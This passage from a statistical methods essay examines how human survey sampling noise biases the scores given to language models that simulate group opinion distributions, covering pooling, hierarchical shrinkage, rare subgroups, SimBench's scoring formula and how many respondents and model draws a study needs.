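Scoring against each sample separately also adds more finite-sample bias than scoring against the pool, because each sample is noisier. Even if the surveys did not differ, a perfect simulator in the main example would average 0.018 against the separate samples and 0.009 against the pool. A gap between the two scores therefore does not prove that the sources disagree.

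Pooling is riskier when the model gives a different answer for each group and the researcher pools those answers too. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model swaps the two probabilities. The pooled TV is zero, although the TV within each group is 0.6. They also warn against using population weights to add up overlapping groups, such as women and young people, because this would count young women twice.

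### Hierarchical estimates

Hierarchical models are a compromise between pooling the samples and keeping them separate. The Dirichlet-multinomial model assumes that the sources' true shares follow a Dirichlet distribution around overall shares $m_i$, and that each sample is a random draw from its source. A concentration parameter $\kappa$ controls how similar the sources are. If $n$ people in a sample include $x_i$ who chose option $i$, the estimated share for that source is

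$$\frac{x_i+\kappa m_i}{n+\kappa}.$$

This is the same as adding $\kappa$ imaginary respondents who answer like the average source. The between-sample variance of a share is $m_i(1-m_i)/(\kappa+1)$, so $\tau=0.04$ on an evenly split question gives $\kappa \approx 155$. A sample of 500 then keeps 76% of its deviation from the average, and a sample of 20 keeps 11%. If 14 of 20 people say yes, the estimate is 0.52 instead of 0.70.

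Researchers often use such models for small subgroups, where this shrinkage removes a lot of noise but also pulls the groups' estimates together. With 20 people in each group and $\tau=0.04$, the estimated shares have a standard deviation of only about 0.014 across groups. If the model being scored ignores the differences between groups, it will then look better than it should.

The following table compares two models on many groups of 20. One gives every group's true share, and the other always gives the overall share of 0.50.

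| Human target | Average TV, correct for every group | Average TV, same answer for all groups |
|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0 | 0.032 |
| Raw sample shares | 0.088 | 0.093 |
| Hierarchical estimates | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Average over posterior draws | 0.042 | 0.032 |

The raw shares are noisy but rank the models correctly on average. The hierarchical estimates reverse the ranking because they hardly differ between groups.

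Another common approach, shown in the last row, is to draw many plausible sets of true shares from the hierarchical model's posterior, compute the distance to each, and average the distances. Each draw adds a second round of noise, as a bootstrap resample does, so the correct model's score rises from 0.030 to 0.042. The average is right for the model that gives every group the same answer, because that model contains no information about individual groups beyond what is in the prior.

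A more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification, pulls small groups' estimates towards a prediction based on their features instead of the overall average, then combines them using census counts. Rennard and Xypolopoulos call it the standard for small groups, and argue that their own data support its usual assumption that a group's opinions are roughly the sum of its features' effects. The method should do less harm than shrinking every group to the same average, but it favours language models that combine features in the same way. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for sparse groups as long as researchers state what it assumes. The unbiased squared distance on the raw shares, averaged over many groups, is safer for ranking models.

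### The limits of two or three sources

All of these methods need a value for the between-sample variance, and a few sources cannot provide a reliable one. If the sources' shares are roughly normal, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation (including sampling noise) covers these multiples of the observed value:

| Number of sources | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
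| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

For the four surveys with yes shares between 0.45 and 0.55, the estimate of $\tau$ was 0.038, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.16. With fewer surveys, the estimate is often zero or negative even when the surveys really differ. If $\tau$ is 0.04 and each survey has 500 people, this happens 37% of the time with two surveys and 21% of the time with three. A researcher who then concludes that the surveys agree will set the floor much too low.

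Using many questions, such as the 13 benchmarks above, helps to estimate the average variance. But the same few organisations supply all the answers, and each organisation's errors are related across questions. In the study by Mercer and Lau, for example, one of the three probability panels gave the highest estimate for all four government benefits. Thirteen questions put to the same three panels are therefore much less informative than 13 questions each put to an independent set of panels.

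With only two or three sources, a researcher also cannot tell why they differ. One of the probability panels ran its own fieldwork and began two weeks after the others, so an unusual result there could come from the panel, the date or the way the vendor ran the survey. Separating these causes would require varying them independently, for example by asking two versions of a question on each panel. If there are only two sources and they disagree, the researcher cannot tell from the answers alone which is closer to the truth.

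With so few sources, the researcher should report the model's distance from each one and calculate the pool's effective sample size for several plausible values of $\tau$. Pooling two surveys of 1,000 people on an evenly split question gives an effective sample size of 769 if $\tau$ is 0.02 and 270 if $\tau$ is 0.04.

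## Unequal sample sizes and how many responses to collect

Even large surveys contain small groups, and the sampling floor is higher for smaller groups. Differences in raw scores between groups therefore partly reflect group size, so an apparent pattern in the model's errors can come from the survey instead.

### Rare groups in the Pew data

Republican atheists and Black Republicans are among the rarest combinations in the Pew data. Each is about a seventh as common as it would be if the two traits were unrelated. Rennard and Xypolopoulos call this ratio co-occurrence surprise, so a low value means an unusual combination. They used it to test whether models simulate unusual combinations worst, a prediction from earlier work on open-ended text by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) and by Liu, Diab and Fried (2024).

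Average raw error was highest for the most unusual combinations, which seemed to confirm this, but these groups also have few respondents, and raw error was generally higher in smaller groups. For Republican atheists, noise accounted for an estimated 0.099 of the raw error of 0.277. This estimate is the floor for an evenly split four-option question with about 49 respondents. The remaining 0.178 is slightly lower than the average for typical groups.

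| Quantities compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Group size and raw error | −0.26 |
| Co-occurrence ratio and error after subtracting noise | +0.13 (P = 0.01) |
| Co-occurrence ratio and raw error, groups of at least 100 | +0.04 (not significant) |

If unusual combinations were harder to simulate, the last two correlations would be negative. The first row is the closest available figure from before the correction, because Rennard and Xypolopoulos report the uncorrected effect of unusualness as bin averages, not as a correlation.

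Subtracting the noise floor of 0.099 from the measured 0.277 leaves 0.178, which is probably too low, because subtracting the floor overcorrects when a model is clearly wrong. With 49 respondents, the model with shares from 0.40 to 0.10 has a true TV of 0.200 and an average measured TV of 0.215, so noise adds only 0.015, much less than the floor. The true error for Republican atheists is therefore likely between 0.178 and 0.277.

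The next table shows how both kinds of score can mislead. The model gives the four options shares of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and every group is split evenly among them, so the true TV is 0.10 for every group.

| Respondents in the group | Average raw TV | Average excess distance | Average unbiased squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.172 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
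| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.010 |

Raw TV makes the model look worst on the smallest group, and excess distance makes it look best there. Only the squared distance is the same for all three groups.

On average, raw TV is never too low and excess distance is never too high, so a difference between groups is most convincing when it appears in both scores. In the Pew data, the difference has opposite signs in the two scores, so neither is enough to determine whether unusual combinations are harder.

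The check on groups of at least 100 people is better evidence. Noise adds little at that size when a model's error is around 0.2, and the relationship with unusualness disappears. However, the check leaves out many of the rarest groups, which the prediction was about. I would conclude that unusual combinations are no harder to simulate when Pew has at least 100 respondents for them. The data give no good reason to believe that the very rarest groups are harder to simulate, but a small effect would not show up in them.

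### Other comparisons with unequal noise

The TV floor also rises with the number of answer options, which can create the same kind of false pattern. With 100 respondents and evenly spread answers, the floor is 0.04 for a yes/no question and 0.12 for a ten-point scale. If one topic has mostly yes/no questions and another has mostly ten-point scales, the model will tend to look better on the first topic even if it predicts both equally well.

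Researchers may also draw different numbers of answers from different models. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried a readout in which 100 personas represented each group, but each persona answered only a random tenth of the questions, leaving about ten answers per question. In the running case, a perfect simulator read out this way would have an average TV of about 0.23 against 100 respondents. GPT-4o-mini with stated percentages scored better than that, at 0.212 on one-feature groups. This comparison supports Rennard and Xypolopoulos's warning against using the ten-answer distributions to judge accuracy.

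They did use these distributions for another measure. For each two-feature group, they tested whether the model's error was closer to its error for one of the features or to the sum of its errors for both. Noise favours the single-feature explanation because the test uses whichever of the two features fits better. When they doubled the number of answers per question for Mistral-7B, the share of cases best explained by a single feature fell from 77.8% to 74.4%, even though the model was the same.

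To allow for this, they simulated a model that combines features perfectly and gave it the same amount of noise. A single feature still won 40% of the time with the noise of stated percentages, and 55% of the time with that of ten sampled answers. An observed share of 78% is well above both simulated values, but it is less impressive with ten answers than with stated percentages.

Some comparisons remain valid despite unequal sample sizes. Czolgowski and Iyasele had roughly 50 respondents per Slovak group and 130 to 150 per Chinese or American group. If answers were spread evenly over their ten-point scale, the floors for normalized $W_1$ would differ by less than 0.02. A difference that small cannot explain their most surprising result, which was that Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, scored 0.436 on the Chinese groups, the worst average for any model and country.

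### Human sampling noise in SimBench

SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, combines 20 datasets with very different numbers of respondents. Its main split takes at most 500 questions from each, for a total of 7,167 test cases. The table gives the floor for three of the datasets, assuming answers are spread evenly over the stated number of options.

| Dataset | Average responses per question | Options | Approximate TV floor |
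|---|---|---|---|
| Choices13k (choices between two gambles) | 17 | 2 | 0.098 |
| ChaosNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 100 | 3 | 0.056 |
| OpinionQA (Pew survey questions) | 5,339 | 5 | 0.011 |

Two other datasets, DICES and NumberGame, have a minimum group size of ten people. Together with Choices13k, they supply 1,500 of the test cases, or about a fifth. Hu and colleagues set minimum group sizes of 100 or 300 for most of their datasets and acknowledge that some have larger margins of error, but the score does not correct for the floor.

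For question $i$, with observed human shares $\hat p_i$, model shares $q_i$ and a flat guess $u$, the score is

$$S_i = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\hat p_i,q_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}\mathrm{TV}(\hat p_j,u)}\right),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions in that dataset. Noise in the human shares raises the numerator, which lowers the score. It also raises the denominator, because a small sample from a divided population looks less evenly divided than the population is. These two effects do not generally cancel. A good model gains more spurious distance than the flat guess does, since noise adds most to distances that are close to zero.

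Suppose that for every question in a dataset, 60% of the population says yes, so the flat guess has a true TV of 0.10. With 17 respondents per question, the average measured TV is 0.128 for the flat guess and 0.095 for a perfect simulator. The perfect simulator therefore scores only 26 out of 100.

| Model's yes share | Score with no sampling noise | 17 respondents | 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
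| 0.60 (perfect) | 100 | 26 | 88 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 18 | 50 |
| 0.50 (flat guess) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −100 | −59 | −100 |

Noise pulls both good and bad scores towards zero. Averaging over 500 questions makes the score more precise but leaves this compression in place.

Noise does not seem to undermine SimBench's conclusion that models predict people's choices less well than their stated opinions. Hu and colleagues cite Choices13k as evidence for this conclusion, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 5.5 on it, compared with 67.2 on OpinionQA. If Choices13k were like the example above, a measured score of 5.5 would correspond to a true score of about 12, so noise would account for only a small part of the gap. The Moral Machine dilemmas also support the conclusion, because all five leading models score below zero on them even though the groups have at least 100 people. Still, 100 is not an achievable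 score on Choices13k.

The denominator also affects how much each dataset counts. When people's answers are almost evenly divided, the flat guess is close to them and the denominator is small, so a given reduction in TV raises the score more. This can change rankings. Qwen2.5-72B has a lower average TV than Llama-3.1-Minitaur-8B (0.283 against 0.292) but also a lower SimBench score (13.3 against 14.5). Small samples raise the denominator most in datasets with almost evenly divided answers, so they reduce the weight of those datasets.

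Selecting questions on which the observed human answers look divided also favours models with flat answers. With 17 respondents from the 60–40 population, 27% of samples contain 8 or 9 yes answers and look almost perfectly divided. A flat guess has a TV of 0.03 from those samples, while a perfect simulator has a TV of 0.07 or 0.13. This bias could affect a result from Hu and colleagues, who grouped questions by how divided people were. They found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improves scores where people agree and lowers them where people are most divided. I expect this pattern would survive, because it is strong (a correlation of −0.94 across the groups) and most SimBench datasets are too large for the bias to matter much. Repeating the analysis without the small datasets would be an easy check.

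SimBench's second split covers demographic groups and uses only five large surveys, with at least 300 people per group. Hu and colleagues sensibly left out combinations of traits because the samples would have been too small. They found that scores fell when models simulated a group instead of the whole population, by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice.

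Noise lowers the scores of smaller groups in this comparison too. On an evenly split four-option question, a perfect simulator would lose about 11 points with 300 respondents and 3 points with 5,339. Current models would lose much less because most of their errors are larger than the noise. Noise probably explains only a small part of the measured drops, but it affects the categories with the smallest groups most. Hu and colleagues also chose questions on which the groups' observed answers differed most, and they note that this probably makes the drops larger than on typical questions.

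### Making comparisons fair

The best way to compare models is to score them all on the same questions and against the same respondents. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had results from GPT-5.5 for only two of their 15 survey waves, so they compared it with GPT-4o-mini on those two and found that GPT-5.5's error was 34–38% lower. Using GPT-4o-mini's average over all 15 waves would have been less fair because the human data in one of the two waves were noisier than usual. The split-half distance for one-feature groups was 0.096 in that wave, compared with 0.079 over all waves.

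With this approach, the researcher must drop any question or group that one of the models did not answer. If a model refuses or fails more often on certain topics, the remaining questions may be unrepresentative.

When models answer the same questions, the statistical test should be paired. SimBench gives every model the same test cases, but Hu and colleagues compare neighbouring models with $t$-tests that treat their scores as independent. Llama-3.1-405B scores 28.40 (standard error 0.49) and the low-effort version of o4-mini scores 27.77 (standard error 0.51), a difference of 0.63. The standard error of this difference is 0.71 if the scores are independent, but it would be 0.32 if the two models' question scores had a correlation of 0.8. The difference would then be close to the usual threshold for significance.

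Matching does not help compare groups, because each group contains different people. Researchers can instead cut the samples to a common size. To compare a group of 1,000 with a group of 20, they draw 20 people at random from the larger group, score the model against them, repeat this many times and average the scores. The average estimates what the model would typically score against 20 people from the larger group, so any remaining difference in noise comes from the pattern of answers, not the number of people.

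This greatly reduces sensitivity, because every score now has the noise of the smallest sample. Suppose a model has a true TV of 0.10 from one evenly split group and 0.05 from another. With 1,000 respondents per group, its average scores differ by 0.049. With 20 per group, they differ by only 0.010. Averaging over many random draws from the large group reduces the scatter but does not restore the lost difference. Choosing a common size of about 100 and leaving out the groups that fall short is usually better.

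Excess distance uses all the respondents and needs no repeated draws. But it overcorrects when groups are small, so it is most useful beside the raw score, as a lower limit on the average true distance. When a study has many questions per group, the unbiased squared distance is a better choice.

Finally, the researcher can repeat the analysis using only large groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this to check their finding that simulated answers are more spread out than real ones. For three-feature groups, the entropy gap was 0.234 nats overall and 0.222 nats in groups of at least 100, so small samples did not cause it.

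Setting a minimum group size changes which people the study describes, so it works better as a check than as the main analysis. Czolgowski and Iyasele required only ten respondents per group, and this removed nine of their 72 groups. Seven of the nine were American, leaving 17 American groups and 23 from each of the other countries. A minimum of 100 would have removed many more.

### Choosing the number of respondents

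A researcher who has not yet collected the data can choose a sample size that makes the floor acceptably low. Solving the TV floor formula for the number of respondents gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{2\pi f^2}\left(\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}\right)^2,$$

where $f$ is the desired floor and the model's probabilities are exact. The answer shares $p_i$ are unknown before the survey, but evenly spread answers are the worst case. For $K$ options, the formula then reduces to $n \approx (K-1)/(2\pi f^2)$.

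| Desired TV floor | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 190 | 570 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 4,800 | 14,300 |

If a pilot survey suggests that most people will choose the same answer, fewer respondents are enough. With four options and answers split 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, reaching a floor of 0.02 takes about 400 people instead of 1,200.

These are effective sample sizes. Multiplying them by the expected design effect gives the number of interviews needed. With the design effects of 1.8 to 2.0 in the Pew data, an effective sample of 1,200 requires about 2,100 to 2,400 interviews.

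Differences between survey sources also limit how accurate a single survey can be. The three probability panels in Mercer and Lau's comparison differed by about 1.65 percentage points after removing sampling noise. If answers to an evenly split yes/no question varied that much between panels, a perfect simulator would have an average TV of at least 0.013 from any one panel, even if the panel interviewed everyone it could reach. It would then be better to spread the money over several panels than to pay for 1,600 respondents from one panel to reach a floor of 0.01.

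### Balancing respondents and model draws

If the model's shares are also estimated by sampling, $1/n$ in the floor formula becomes $1/n+1/m$, where $m$ is the number of draws. With 1,000 respondents and exact probabilities, the floor in the running case is 0.022. With 100 model draws instead of exact probabilities, it rises to 0.072, as it would if the researcher kept exact probabilities but discarded all but 91 of the respondents.

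The cheapest balance depends on the two prices. For a fixed floor, the total cost is lowest when

$$\frac{m}{n}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of one interview}}{\text{cost of one draw}}}.$$

If an interview costs as much as 100 draws, the researcher should take ten draws per respondent. Reaching a floor of 0.02 in the running case then takes about 1,310 respondents and 13,100 draws. Reading the model's probabilities directly would remove the noise from the draws, but it may measure a different distribution.

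### Separating two models

A study with a low floor may still be unable to tell two models apart. Suppose the models' true TVs are 0.05 and 0.08, and we want the closer model to get the lower score in 95% of surveys. The calculation is simple for a yes/no question on which the population is evenly split.

If the models' yes shares are 0.55 and 0.58, the worse model scores better only when the sample's yes share is above 0.565, the midpoint between them. The sample would have to overshoot the population share of 0.50 by 6.5 points, which has a 5% chance of happening with 160 respondents. If the yes shares are instead 0.55 and 0.42, the midpoint is 0.485, so an error of 1.5 points can reverse the ranking. Keeping the chance of that to 5% takes about 3,000 respondents.

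With many questions, each one needs far fewer respondents. The last column assumes 100 such questions, different respondents for each question, and exact model probabilities.

| Direction of the two models' errors | Respondents for one question | Respondents for each of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 160 | Fewer than 10 |
| Opposite | 3,000 | 35 |
| Same on half the questions, opposite on half | Not applicable | 20 |

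The four-option running example falls between the extremes. Suppose each model's error is the same size on all four options, and the models err in the same direction on two options and in opposite directions on the other two. One question then needs about 1,500 respondents. A researcher who does not know whether the models err in the same direction should plan for opposite directions.

If the same people answer all 100 questions, their answers are likely to be correlated, so the study needs more people than the last column shows. It would still need far fewer interviews in total than if it drew a new sample for every question.

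A design with many questions and few respondents ranks the models well but gives poor estimates of their distances from the population. With 20 respondents per yes/no question, the models with true TVs of 0.05 and 0.08 have average measured TVs of about 0.097 and 0.112. A researcher who also wants to know the distances should use the unbiased squared distance or collect more answers per question.

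Any of these plans can fail if the researcher takes too few model draws. If two models' yes shares are 0.55 and 0.58 and the researcher takes 100 draws from each, the worse model gets the lower score about a third of the time, even if the survey covers the whole population. Reducing this to 5% requires about 1,500 draws from each model.

### What a study should report

Readers can recompute the floor only if they know the sample size for each question and group. The average sample size across questions is not enough, because the smallest samples have a disproportionate effect on the average floor. For example, if half the questions have 10 respondents and half have 134, the average is 72, but the average floor is about 70% higher than if every question had 72.

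A study should therefore state:

- the number of respondents for each question and group, with the design effect or effective sample size if the answers are weighted
- the observed human share for every option, and any options that the researcher combined or left out, including refusals
- the method for reading out the model's distribution, the sampling settings, and the number of draws or repeated calls per question
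- the exact distance formula, including the logarithm base and any rescaling
- the minimum group size and which groups it excluded
- the survey sources, how many people each one contributed, and whether the researcher pooled the answers before scoring or averaged the scores afterwards
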